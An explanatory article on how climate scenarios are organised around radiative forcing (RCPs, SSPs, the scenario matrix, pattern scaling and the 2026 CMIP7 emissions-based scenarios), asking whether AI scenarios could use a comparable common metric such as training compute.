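# Can AI scenarios be organised around a common metric, as climate scenarios use radiative forcing?

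## What do climate scenarios use radiative forcing for?

Climate researchers organise scenarios of the future in a grid. One axis shows levels of radiative forcing, a physical measure of how strongly human activity pushes the climate towards warming, and the other shows storylines about how society might develop. AI scenarios could perhaps take the same form if some quantity could replace forcing, such as the computation used to train AI systems or a score of their capabilities.

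Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine particles in the air) and other factors. Climate scenarios use pre-industrial times as the baseline. In climate research, a scenario is a plausible and consistent description of how the future might unfold, with no probability attached.

Three groups of researchers need climate scenarios. Economists and energy analysts use integrated assessment models, which calculate economic activity, energy, land use and emissions together. These models usually divide the world into a dozen or so regions and advance about a decade at a time. Climate scientists use Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land, ice and vegetation, and the movement of carbon between them, over thousands of grid cells. The third group studies how a given climate would affect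 things like harvests, water supplies or health, and how people might adapt. Each group needs results from the others, and until about 2010 they worked in sequence, each passing its results to the next.

### The old sequence and the parallel process

Climate scenarios used to be developed in sequence. Integrated assessment modellers turned a storyline about population, growth and technology into emissions, climate modellers turned the emissions into temperature and rainfall, and impact researchers then used those results. *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes how long this took. Work on one widely used set of emissions scenarios started in 1997 and took about three years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, could review the first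 climate results from that set in 2001, but fuller climate results, and the impact studies that drew on them, had to wait for its 2007 report. Another volume of that report presented results from a newer generation of climate models, which the impact studies had not used. Anyone comparing the costs of warming with the costs of preventing it therefore had to work with inconsistent figures.

Moss and colleagues described a remedy that started in the middle of the chain. Researchers first agreed on a few levels of forcing for 2100, without settling what kind of society would produce them. Climate modellers could begin their long simulations at once while other teams wrote the storylines, and researchers would combine the two afterwards.

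To supply climate modellers with inputs, the researchers reviewed 324 published scenarios, found 32 that met their criteria and had the necessary data, and picked one for each of four forcing levels. They wanted an even number so that nobody would mistake the middle one for a best estimate. The four became the Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. An RCP is a path of greenhouse gas concentrations over time, labelled by the forcing it reaches around 2100. The pathways are called "representative" because each is only one of many possible routes to its forcing level. In RCP8.5, forcing passes 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 and is still rising. In RCP6.0 and RCP4.5, it levels off after 2100, with greenhouse gases equivalent to about 850 and 650 parts per million of carbon dioxide respectively. In RCP2.6, it peaks at around 3 watts per square metre before 2100 and then falls.

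The social side of the parallel process was still slow. The RCPs came out in 2011 and the finished storylines in 2017, although parts of them circulated several years earlier. But the delay no longer held up other researchers. Hundreds of studies combined the new storylines with climate simulations that modellers had already run from the RCPs, so they did not have to wait for anyone to run a climate model on the storylines' own emissions.

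### The five societies

Those storylines are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how society might develop without new climate policy or climate damage, with figures for variables such as population and income. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2013) explained how to choose them. Scenario writers had often started from two driving forces that seemed important and uncertain, then worked out what followed. O'Neill and colleagues proposed starting instead from the outcomes that matter to climate research, which are how hard it will be to cut emissions (mitigation) and to cope with a changed climate (adaptation), and then choosing societies that differ in those two respects. Mitigation is hard for a society that would emit a great deal if left to itself, or that lacks the technology, money or institutions to change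 course. Adaptation is hard if, for example, many of a society's people live in poor housing on a low coast and its government works badly.

| Pathway | Storyline | Difficulty of mitigation | Difficulty of adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainable development | Low | Low |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3 | Regional rivalry | High | High |
| SSP4 | Inequality | Low | High |
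| SSP5 | Fossil-fuelled development | High | Low |

Expert teams wrote the five narratives first and then turned them into numbers, as *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2016) reports. Each SSP has one projection of population and education and one of urbanisation, while three teams of economists modelled income. Six integrated assessment models then projected these societies' energy use, land use and emissions. Without new climate policy, yearly carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 ranged from about 25 billion tonnes to more than 120 billion.

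### Why each half is incomplete

Neither an RCP nor an SSP is a scenario by itself, and the designers meant it that way.

An RCP does not describe a particular society. Each of the four RCPs came from an integrated assessment model that assumed a certain population and economy, but users set those assumptions aside and keep only the emissions, concentrations and land use. They have to, because the four RCPs came from four models with different assumptions. As Moss and colleagues warned, RCP8.5, for instance, cannot serve as the "no climate policy" version of the world behind RCP2.6, because the two worlds differ in much more than policy.

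An SSP contains no climate policy and no climate damage. Any real society over the next century will have some of both, and O'Neill and colleagues conceded that the SSPs "may not describe plausible assumptions for the future". The SSPs leave out policy and damage so that different studies can measure the effects of their own policy or kind of damage against the same starting point. If SSP3 already included harvests lost to warming, a researcher who used it to estimate lost harvests would count them twice. Similarly, researchers couldn't use SSP1 to find out what a carbon tax achieves if it already included one.

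The framework's third element, the shared policy assumptions, specifies which climate policies a scenario adds to an SSP. These assumptions include whether governments use a carbon tax or technology standards, when they start, which countries take part, and how much help poor countries get with adaptation. The line between the assumptions and the SSPs is sometimes blurry because governments pass laws for mixed reasons, so the rule of thumb is to classify a policy by its main purpose. For example, a renewable power quota that a country adopts to secure its energy supply belongs in the SSP, while a stricter quota that it adopts to cut emissions belongs in the policy assumptions.

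### Reading the matrix

The scenario matrix crosses levels of a common metric with storylines about society, so that each cell is one scenario. The common metric is the single quantity that labels one axis and connects it to the other. In *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research*, van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2013) used forcing levels as the rows and SSPs as the columns. They reserved "pathway" for a row or a column and "scenario" for a cell, which combines a forcing level, an SSP and policy assumptions.

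In the cell called SSP2-4.5, for example, the first number identifies the society and the second the forcing in 2100. The specification for climate modellers, in *update of RCP4.5 based on SSP2* from CEDA, a British archive of environmental data, combines SSP2 socioeconomic conditions with a forcing path close to that of RCP4.5, reaching 4.5 watts per square metre in 2100, in simulations that start in 2015. To produce the scenario, integrated assessment modellers first ran SSP2, the middle-of-the-road society, with no new climate policy. In the version that the community adopted as its standard, forcing rose to about 6.7 watts per square metre by the end of the century, with 3.9 °C of warming. The modellers then added policies until emissions fell enough to lower forcing in 2100 by roughly 2 watts, to 4.5. A finished study in this cell therefore includes a population and an economy, climate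 policies, the resulting emissions and land use, and the climate that Earth system models compute from them. An impact researcher can then add estimates of the damage.

A researcher can read the matrix in two directions. Moving down a column tightens the forcing target while keeping the society fixed, which shows how much each further cut costs that society and how much damage it avoids. Moving along a row changes the society while keeping the forcing fixed. Riahi and colleagues did this for the 2.6-watt row and found that the carbon price needed to reach the target differed by about a factor of three between the standard versions of the SSPs. A study that assumed a single society could not have found this difference.

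The grid depends on the claim that quite different societies can arrive at the same forcing. If only one kind of society could reach 4.5 watts per square metre, that row would have one usable cell, and a grid of such rows would just be a list. Van Vuuren and colleagues cited existing climate policy scenarios, in which assumptions about population or economic growth showed very little correlation with the forcing level reached. They did not expect every cell to be usable, and some combinations have turned out to be doubtful.

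### What researchers have done with it

Between 2014 and 2019 researchers published 1,378 analyses that used or developed the SSPs. About half of these (715) applied integrated scenarios, which combine an SSP with a forcing level, and the rest used the SSPs alone. Many studies used only part of an SSP. More than 890 drew on the population figures and more than 780 on the income figures, but a little over 580 used the narratives. Use was also uneven across the combinations, with SSP2 the most popular SSP and RCP8.5 the most popular forcing level. These counts show that several disciplines came to share the framework, which was a large part of its purpose, but they show less clearly whether each study needed both an SSP and a forcing level.

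The second axis matters for some questions. In *Global exposure and vulnerability to multi-sector development and climate change hotspots*, Byers, Gidden and colleagues (2018) estimated how many people in 2050 would live in places where several climate-related risks overlap. They scored each area of land on 14 indicators of stress on water, energy, food and the environment, such as drought, heatwaves and crop yields, and combined the results into a single score from 0 to 9. Areas scoring 5 or more counted as hotspots. They mapped the hotspots at 1.5, 2 and 3 °C of warming and overlaid each map on the populations projected in SSP1, SSP2 and SSP3, which gave nine combinations. They also separately counted people with incomes under $10 a day, whom a single shock could push into poverty.

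For the population as a whole, the level of warming affected exposure more than the choice of society did. With SSP2's population, the number of people in hotspots rose from 1.5 billion at 1.5 °C to 2.7 billion at 2 °C and 4.6 billion at 3 °C. For people vulnerable to poverty, the choice of society mattered more. Exposure in this group was 8 to 32 times greater under SSP3, the world of regional rivalry, than under SSP1, the sustainable one. Calculating that figure required projections of both climate and poverty. The comparison is limited because the nine combinations are not equally likely, as Byers and colleagues acknowledged. For example, holding warming to 1.5 °C would be difficult in a world like SSP3.

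Their vertical axis was also temperature, which comes one step after forcing in the causal chain. They took 30-year slices from climate simulations, mostly runs of RCP8.5, when each simulation passed the chosen level of warming. By then, the practice of combining a physical quantity with a socioeconomic scenario had spread beyond forcing, the quantity it started with.

### The vocabulary of AI

The word "model" means different things in climate science and AI. A climate model simulates the climate, whereas an AI model is the working system itself, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Developers adjust these numbers automatically by exposing the program to data, a process called training. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so which models qualify changes as newer ones appear.

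Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is ten million billion billion operations. Inference compute is the arithmetic used to run a model after training, including the extra arithmetic when a user or developer lets it reason for longer before it answers.

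A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to fix, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers run different models on the same benchmark to compare what they can do.

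## Why can one physical number connect society to the climate?

Radiative forcing can connect the two axes of the scenario matrix because it comes halfway along a chain of causes. People burn fuel, clear forests and raise cattle, which releases gases and particles. The long-lived gases build up in the air, and the higher concentrations reduce the energy the Earth loses to space. The surface then warms until the planet again loses as much energy as it receives. Society affects the global climate almost entirely through radiative forcing, so a researcher who knows the forcing can ignore most of what led to it.

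### From emissions to warming

Oceans and plants take up part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and the rest accumulates in the air. The concentration of carbon dioxide rose from 278 parts per million in 1750 to 410 in 2019. The gas lasts long enough for winds to spread it around the planet, so a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted.

The Earth gains energy as sunlight and loses it as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the outgoing radiation, and adding more of it leaves the planet with a surplus of energy. The standard approximation for the size of this surplus is

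*F* = 5.35 ln(*C*/*C*<sub>0</sub>)

where *F* is the forcing in watts per square metre, *C* is the new concentration, *C*<sub>0</sub> is the starting concentration and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant comes from Myhre, Highwood and colleagues (1998), in *New estimates of radiative forcing due to well mixed greenhouse gases*, and the IPCC's *The Scientific Basis* listed the formula in 2001. Because of the logarithm, each doubling adds the same forcing, whether from 278 to 556 parts per million or from 556 to 1,112. At the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs best, the air already blocks nearly all the radiation, so extra molecules act mostly at the edges of those bands.

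The next step links forcing to temperature. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 assessment, use the equation

Δ*N* = Δ*F* + *α*Δ*T*

Here Δ*F* is the forcing, Δ*T* is the change in average surface temperature, and Δ*N* is the energy surplus at any moment. The feedback parameter *α* is negative because a warmer planet radiates more energy to space. It also includes the effects of other changes that warming causes, such as extra water vapour and different clouds. Just after a sudden rise in forcing, the surface has not yet warmed, so the surplus equals the forcing. The surplus shrinks as the surface warms. When it reaches zero, Δ*T* = −Δ*F*/*α*, so in this approximation eventual warming is proportional to forcing.

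For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the formula gives 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. The best estimates in the 2021 assessment imply an *α* of about −1.3 watts per square metre per degree. Dividing 3.7 by 1.3 gives an eventual warming of about 2.8 °C. The oceans delay the full warming by centuries. If carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, it doubles after 70 years, and the best estimate of the warming by then is only 1.8 °C.

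Current assessed values are slightly higher than the older formula suggests. Forster and colleagues put the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 3.93 watts per square metre, give or take 0.47. Their best estimate of the eventual warming is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Smith, Nicholls and colleagues (2021) explain the increase in forcing in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity Supplementary Material*. Newer data on how the gases absorb radiation raised the figure from 3.71 to 3.75. Fast changes in clouds, water vapour and air temperature, which happen independently of any surface warming, added another 5%. Climate scientists call forcing that includes these changes effective radiative forcing.

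The old formula is still accurate enough to interpret scenario labels. For the rise in carbon dioxide from 278 to 410 parts per million, it gives a forcing of 2.08 watts per square metre, compared with 2.16 in the 2021 assessment. It also reproduces the labels of RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 from their carbon dioxide equivalents of 650 and 850 parts per million.

### Adding the causes together

Every other cause of forcing has its own formula. The refrigerant gas CFC-12 is so sparse that each extra molecule absorbs about as much as the one before, so its forcing rises in a straight line with its concentration, as Czarnecki, Polvani and Pincus (2025) explain. The forcing from methane and from nitrous oxide rises roughly with the square root of concentration, and both formulas include a correction for wavelengths that the two gases share. But all of these formulas give an answer in watts per square metre,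 so researchers can add the results. The 2021 assessment gives these figures for 1750 to 2019:

| Cause | Forcing (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | +2.16 |
| Methane | +0.54 |
| CFCs and similar gases | +0.41 |
| Nitrous oxide | +0.21 |
| Ozone | +0.47 |
| Water vapour that methane adds to the stratosphere | +0.05 |
| Aerosols | −1.06 |
| Changes in land use | −0.20 |
| Soot and other dark particles on snow and ice | +0.08 |
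| Aircraft contrails and the clouds they form | +0.06 |
| **Total** | **+2.72** |

The total could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.96 and 3.48, mostly because the effect of aerosols is hard to measure.

Adding up the watts from different causes is only useful if each watt warms the planet by about the same amount. For causes that act fairly evenly across the globe, Forster and colleagues found that the warming per watt was within 10% of carbon dioxide's.

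Adding up emissions, which come earlier in the chain, works less well. Governments often convert tonnes of methane into "carbon dioxide equivalent" using a fixed factor based on the effects of the two gases over 100 years. But methane breaks down in about a decade while carbon dioxide accumulates, so a fixed factor gives the wrong warming for most dates. Forster and colleagues concluded that emissions paths with the same total on this measure "rarely lead to the same estimated temperature outcome". Forcing avoids this problem because it depends on what is in the air at a given time.

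### How two societies reach the same total

In 2100, one hypothetical society burns a lot of coal but eats little meat. Its air contains 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and its power stations also release sulphur, which forms particles that reflect sunlight. Another society has switched to clean electricity and kept carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million, but its huge cattle herds emit methane, and its cleaner air reflects less sunlight. In the table below, the carbon dioxide figures come from the formula and the others are invented.

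| Cause | Coal society | Cattle society |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | +4.1 | +3.1 |
| Methane and nitrous oxide | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Ozone and other gases | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Aerosols and land use | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| **Total (watts per square metre)** | **+4.5** | **+4.5** |

Two different societies can both belong in the matrix row for 4.5 watts per square metre of radiative forcing. They can even have identical emissions. Twelve billion people who emit two tonnes of carbon dioxide each release as much as six billion who emit four tonnes each.

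Researchers who design climate scenarios rely on the fact that many different social storylines can lead to similar emissions and land use. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) specify the emissions scenarios for the next round of international climate simulations. They call their own storylines "illustrative" for this reason, and they expect later studies to combine the climate results with many different accounts of society.

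### What a climate model needs to know

A climate model uses the amounts of various gases and particles, maps of land use, and natural influences such as volcanoes and the Sun. It does not represent people, so it would calculate the same climate for the coal society if half as many people each emitted twice as much. Society therefore affects the model through more than one number. The forcing level is a label for the whole set of physical inputs, and it predicts their combined effect on global temperature fairly well.

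The location of emissions could still matter for particles and land use, which partly act close to their source. Some studies using a single climate model found such regional effects, but according to the 2026 paper by Van Vuuren and colleagues, climate models do not yet agree on them. The effects may be real, but for now scenario designers have little basis for choosing one regional pattern over another.

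Climate models need so little information about society that researchers can use the same runs for many different social assumptions, which saves a great deal of money. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, estimated that five runs of one 250-year emissions path on a detailed climate model would cost about $325,000 in rented computing. If every new assumption about population or trade needed its own runs, few teams could afford to compare societies.

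### Five tests for a common metric

Any quantity that is to do the same job for AI would need the properties that make forcing useful. The following five tests are this reference's own way of making that comparison exact, and climate researchers do not use them as a checklist. A common metric should:

1. add up different causes in one unit;
2. be reachable from many kinds of society;
3. largely fix the outcome of interest, whatever path led to it;
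4. receive only weak or slow feedback from that outcome;
5. keep its meaning over time.

Test 1 is needed because a scenario contains many causes. If researchers couldn't add them up, each cause would need its own axis, and the table of forcings above would become a ten-dimensional grid. Forcing does well on this test for gases that spread through the whole atmosphere, but less well for causes concentrated in one region, such as aerosols. For those, Forster and colleagues have low confidence that the number of watts predicts the global warming.

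Passing Test 2 gives a row of the matrix more than one usable cell. Forcing passes at most levels because emissions from coal, cattle and cement all count towards the same total. The extremes are harder to reach, since a very high level requires a society that burns enormous amounts of fossil fuel and a very low one requires a society that can cut its emissions quickly.

Passing Test 3 allows climate modellers to ignore the society behind the number. If the coal society and the cattle society had very different climates, modellers could infer little about either from the label "4.5". How much warming 4.5 watts will cause is uncertain, since a doubling of carbon dioxide could plausibly warm the planet by 2.5 °C or by 4 °C. But this uncertainty is about the planet, so it applies equally to both societies. Timing is more of a problem for this test. Because the oceans warm slowly, a world that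 reached 4.5 watts in 2060 would be warmer in 2100 than one that had only just reached it. Scenarios with the same label therefore need reasonably similar paths as well as the same end point.

### Pattern scaling as evidence for test 3

So far this concerns only the global average, whereas farmers and city planners need to know about local changes. Pattern scaling is a method for estimating local climate change from the global mean. Researchers take existing climate simulations and, for each cell of the map, fit a straight line that relates the local change to global warming. Osborn, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of Pattern-Scaled Climate Projections under High-End Warming. Part I*, write this as

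Δ*V* = *a*Δ*T*

where Δ*V* is the local change in, say, temperature, Δ*T* is the global warming, and *a* is the coefficient for that cell. A cell with a coefficient of 1.5 warms by 3 °C when the world warms by 2 °C. The map of all the coefficients is the "pattern". Land usually has higher coefficients than the ocean, and the Arctic has some of the highest.

The method assumes that the pattern is the same whatever path led to a given amount of warming. Its errors are therefore a measure of how much the path matters. Wells, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding pattern scaling errors across a range of emissions pathways*, tested this by taking the pattern from one scenario and using it to predict the temperatures in another. They used eight Earth system models and five scenarios, from SSP1-1.9 to SSP5-8.5, and looked at the errors for 2070 to 2100:

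- When the pattern came from the same scenario, local errors were typically below 0.3 °C.
- When they used the pattern from the highest scenario to predict the lowest, errors mostly stayed below 0.5 °C.
- When they used the pattern from the lowest scenario to predict the highest, errors exceeded 0.5 °C over broad areas.

Global warming late this century is about 1.4 °C in the lowest scenario and 4.4 °C in the highest. An error of 0.3 °C is minor in the highest scenario but is about a fifth of the warming in the lowest. Still, Wells and colleagues point out that patterns usually differ more between climate models than between scenarios.

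Osborn and colleagues studied monthly temperatures over land, mainly with one climate model. Typical errors stayed below 0.25 °C until global warming reached about 3.5 °C. They grew beyond that but remained small compared with the warming itself, and five other climate models gave similar findings. The method looked considerably worse against a single simulation than against the average of four. A single simulation includes random swings in the weather that no estimate from the global mean could predict, so some of the apparent error does not come from the path.

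Lütjens and colleagues started even earlier in the chain, estimating global temperature from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions alone and then local temperatures from global temperature. They fitted these relationships as straight lines without using data from SSP2-4.5, then predicted that scenario's temperatures for 2080 to 2100. In most regions the prediction was within 0.25 °C of the climate model's result. With another climate model, averaged over 50 simulations, the typical local error was about 0.10 °C. A neural network that also received data on methane and aerosols had an error of about 0.14 °C. The network may have used the extra data badly, but one global quantity was enough to predict most of the local warming.

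Rainfall is harder to predict this way. In the same comparison, the neural network was slightly better than the straight line, with a typical error of 0.075 millimetres a day against 0.079. Other surface variables also tend to follow the linear rule less closely than temperature does, according to *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025), which uses pattern scaling as one input to a more elaborate method. All of these studies check pattern scaling against climate models rather than the real climate of 2100, so the strength of their evidence depends on how accurate the models are.

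### Feedback and changes of definition

Test 4 is about the order of the calculation. Researchers choose a forcing level first and then calculate the climate, which only works if the resulting climate does not change the forcing much. The definition of forcing helps a great deal, because forcing only includes changes in the energy balance that do not depend on surface warming. The effects of warming on water vapour, clouds and sea ice go into *α*.

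Two kinds of feedback remain. Warming can change how much carbon dioxide plants and oceans absorb, and it can change society. For example, a hotter world's economy might grow more slowly and emit less, or people might use more air conditioning and emit more. Like the SSPs, the 2026 scenarios of Van Vuuren and colleagues leave out the effects of climate change on society, and the designers acknowledge that this omission matters most in the scenarios with the most warming. The omission is easier to defend for the next few decades because the oceans respond slowly, so much of the warming from today's forcing has yet to arrive. Forcing therefore passes test 4 partly because of physics and partly because the researchers leave out the social feedback.

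Test 5 matters because people compare scenarios that were published decades apart. A watt per square metre is a physical unit and will mean the same in 2100 as it does now, but the estimate of how many watts a given amount of gas produces has changed. In 1990 the IPCC used 4.37 watts for a doubling of carbon dioxide. By 2001 it had lowered this to 3.7, mainly because the earlier formula had not properly accounted for temperature changes in the stratosphere. The figure is now 3.93. These revisions are large enough to affect the labels, since carbon dioxide at 650 parts per million amounts to 4.5 watts under the 2001 formula and about 4.9 under the current one. The problem is limited because scenario teams publish the concentrations as well as the label, so anyone can recalculate an old scenario's forcing with the newer formula.

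## Where does radiative forcing fall short, and what do the 2026 climate scenarios use?

Climate researchers have already had to fix the scenario matrix that others might borrow for AI. The newest climate scenarios, published in April 2026, still separate climate from society, but their names no longer include radiative forcing.

### Cells that modellers could not fill

With seven forcing levels and five societies, the matrix has 35 cells, but integrated assessment modellers could not produce a scenario for every cell. In several models, only SSP5, the fossil-fuelled society, emitted enough to reach 8.5 watts per square metre. The modellers also could not get SSP3, the world of regional rivalry, down to 2.6 or 1.9 watts. These results alone cast doubt on six cells.

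These cells are better called unlikely than impossible, because the results depend on the shared policy assumptions as well as on the society. In SSP3, modellers assumed that countries would be slow to coordinate their climate policies. A modeller who assumed faster cooperation might reach a lower forcing level, but would have to explain why rival blocs cooperate on climate and on little else.

Researchers often used the doubtful pairings of SSP and forcing level anyway. Some of these pairings did little harm, because a study of the next two decades hardly depends on the forcing level in 2100, and a researcher who takes only the population figures from an SSP is not claiming that the society it describes would produce that climate. Some researchers chose an extreme pairing on purpose to test how sensitive a result was. The mismatch matters more when researchers present the pairing as one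 possible world.

The two axes are therefore independent in the sense that climate modellers need, but the chance of ever reaching 8.5 watts still depends heavily on the society, which a grid of equal squares doesn't show. Comparisons along a row can also be incomplete. The threefold range of carbon prices that Riahi and colleagues found in the 2.6-watt row leaves out SSP3, which had no price to include, although it is one of the two societies in which cutting emissions is hardest.

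*Climate science is about to make a huge mistake* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank AEI, argues that separating forcing pathways from complete scenarios left climate modellers with no definite way to check whether a pathway was plausible. It argues that the pathways became central to climate research regardless. The commentary was a response to *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios* (Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues, 2024), which argued for keeping the separation so that a few expensive climate simulations could serve researchers with very different questions about society.

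The commentary is right that someone needs to check plausibility, but this does not require rejoining the axes. Modellers can make sure that at least one believable society reaches a given level before they spend money on simulating the resulting climate. Development of the 2026 scenarios roughly followed this approach. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that, for the highest scenario, modelling teams tried versions of both SSP3 and SSP5 and found that the two could produce fairly similar emissions. The new top level is lower than 8.5 watts, and more than one kind of society can reach it.

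### When equal forcing gives unequal climates

Aerosols fall out of the air within days or weeks, so much of their effect stays near their source. Two scenarios could have the same global radiative forcing even if one has its haze over South Asia and the other over North America. Land use raises a similar problem, because planting a forest stores carbon but also changes how much sunlight the ground there reflects.

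Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *The need for carbon-emissions-driven climate projections in CMIP7* (Sanderson, Booth and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing consensus that shifts in regional pollution have a large and detectable effect on the climate. Van Vuuren and colleagues set regional patterns aside because climate models disagree about them, and note that the local responses are also small compared with natural variability. But they accept that aerosols have shaped regional climates and will be among the main influences on them in the coming decades. Disagreement between models mostly means that nobody can yet give a planner in Delhi a reliable correction for an effect, and it is weak evidence that the effect is absent.

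Meinshausen and colleagues concede that short-lived pollutants cannot be separated from society as cleanly as carbon dioxide can. They suggest a dedicated experiment in which climate modellers would simulate several societies with the same global emissions and see whether the climates differ.

Even without regional effects, the rows of the matrix cannot be very close together. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest that two scenarios may need to differ by 0.25 to 0.3 °C of global warming for climate models to show significant differences between them.

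Paths that overshoot a level and then return to it show more clearly that climates can differ at the same forcing. Suppose warming peaks at 1.6 °C in one world and 1.8 °C in another, and both then come down to the same forcing by 2100. According to Meinshausen and colleagues, glaciers and sea level could differ substantially between the two, because they respond to warming accumulated over decades. A label that gives only the forcing in 2100 would be the same for both. Climate modellers have simulated few overshoots so far, so it is also hard to test whether shortcuts such as pattern scaling still work while the world is cooling.

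### Seven scenarios named after emissions

The new scenarios belong to the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which modelling groups run the same experiments so that they can compare results. Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design in April 2026, and the emissions data followed on 1 September. The table combines their descriptions with figures from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026). Hausfather estimated the warming with a simple climate model.

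| Scenario | Course of emissions | Society | Total CO<sub>2</sub>, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Net CO<sub>2</sub> in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | SSP3 | 3,820 | 55 | 3.3 |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then down to net zero | SSP5 | 2,566 | −1 | 2.8 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | SSP2 | 2,814 | 34 | 2.9 |
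| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then down to net zero | SSP2 | 1,757 | −9 | 2.3 |
| Low | Fast cuts that will probably keep warming below 2 °C | SSP2 | 673 | −9 | 1.8 |
| Very Low | The fastest plausible cuts, with as little overshoot of 1.5 °C as possible | SSP1 | 310 | −6 | 1.6 |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts and a higher peak, then very large removals | SSP2 | 384 | −25 | 1.7 |

The societies in the table are only the ones that modellers used to generate the emissions.

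The range is much narrower than that of the previous set, which ran from 1.5 °C to 4.7 °C in the same simple model. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider the old top scenario, SSP5-8.5, implausible now that renewable energy has become cheap and many countries have climate policies. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the present course to real progress, and the rest to SSP5-8.5 never having been very likely. Extreme warming is still possible, because the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate suggests. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

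The 2026 scenarios also no longer include worlds without any climate policy, which used to serve as baselines. They start from current policies, which weaken, continue or strengthen depending on the scenario.

### The damage that the scenarios leave out

Van Vuuren and colleagues kept one assumption from earlier scenarios by asking integrated assessment modellers to leave out the effects of warming on farming, energy use, economic growth and nature. One reason is the risk of counting damage twice. Another is that these models represent only some kinds of damage, often with little regional detail, so including only those would give a partial and rather arbitrary account.

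Leaving out climate damage matters most in High, where Hausfather estimates that warming passes 2 °C in the 2040s and 3 °C in the 2080s. The scenario's economy keeps burning fuel as if harvests, ports and workers were unaffected. Real damage might slow that economy, and it might also alarm governments into cutting emissions or leave them too poor and divided to do so. Van Vuuren and colleagues therefore call the scenarios plausible only on the assumption that climate change has no impacts, which is a lot to assume of a world 3.3 °C warmer.

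Damage still affects some storylines. In High-to-Low and Medium-to-Low, governments may start cutting emissions late because they have seen the damage warming does. In that case, the scenario includes the political reaction to damage but not the economic losses.

It is unknown how much this distorts the results. Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage modellers to produce versions that include damage and check whether global emissions change substantially. If emissions barely change, leaving damage out is a harmless simplification, but if they change a lot, forcing does worse on the fourth of the five tests than it seemed to.

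### Starting from emissions

For the previous set of scenarios, integrated assessment modellers started from a target level of forcing and worked backwards to emissions that would produce it. All the teams calculated forcing with the same simple climate model, as Sanderson and colleagues describe, so they agreed on what counted as 2.6 watts per square metre. Climate modellers then received the resulting concentrations, so every Earth system model used the same amount of carbon dioxide in the air, however much its own simulated oceans and forests would have absorbed.

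Fixing concentrations made the rows of the matrix consistent by leaving out a large uncertainty. Sanderson and colleagues calculated the emissions each Earth system model implied when it followed the fixed concentrations of SSP1-1.9. Total emissions from 2014 until net zero ranged from 200 to 280 billion tonnes of carbon. A government that wanted to know how much the world could still emit would therefore get a different answer from each model for the same scenario.

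In most of the 2026 runs, modellers supply carbon dioxide emissions and the Earth system model calculates how much stays in the air, so concentrations can differ widely between models. In an earlier experiment of this kind, models given the SSP5-8.5 emissions produced concentrations that differed by about 200 parts per million in 2100, up from 20 in 2014. By the standard formula, going from 1,000 to 1,200 parts per million adds about 1 watt per square metre of radiative forcing, which is half the difference between SSP2 without climate policy and SSP2-4.5.

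The change applies only to carbon dioxide. Methane, nitrous oxide and refrigerant gases still enter the models as concentrations, and models without a carbon cycle also use a standard concentration path for carbon dioxide. Modelling groups that can work from emissions also run the Medium scenario with prescribed carbon dioxide concentrations, to measure how much the carbon cycle adds to the spread in results.

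The new method makes the models harder to check. In simulations of the past, a model that calculates its own carbon dioxide concentration can drift from the measured record. For 2005 to 2014, the middle half of such simulations spanned 0.45 °C of warming, compared with 0.25 °C when the same models used fixed concentrations. When a model gets the warming wrong, researchers have more trouble telling whether the error lies in its carbon cycle or its physics.

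### What the new names gain and lose

Once each model calculates its own concentrations, a scenario no longer has a single forcing level. A scenario labelled 4.5 could produce 4.2 watts per square metre in one model and 5 in another. Sanderson and colleagues expected this problem and thought that words might work better than numbers as labels, partly because a label may also need to convey how quickly emissions fall or how much carbon dioxide people remove.

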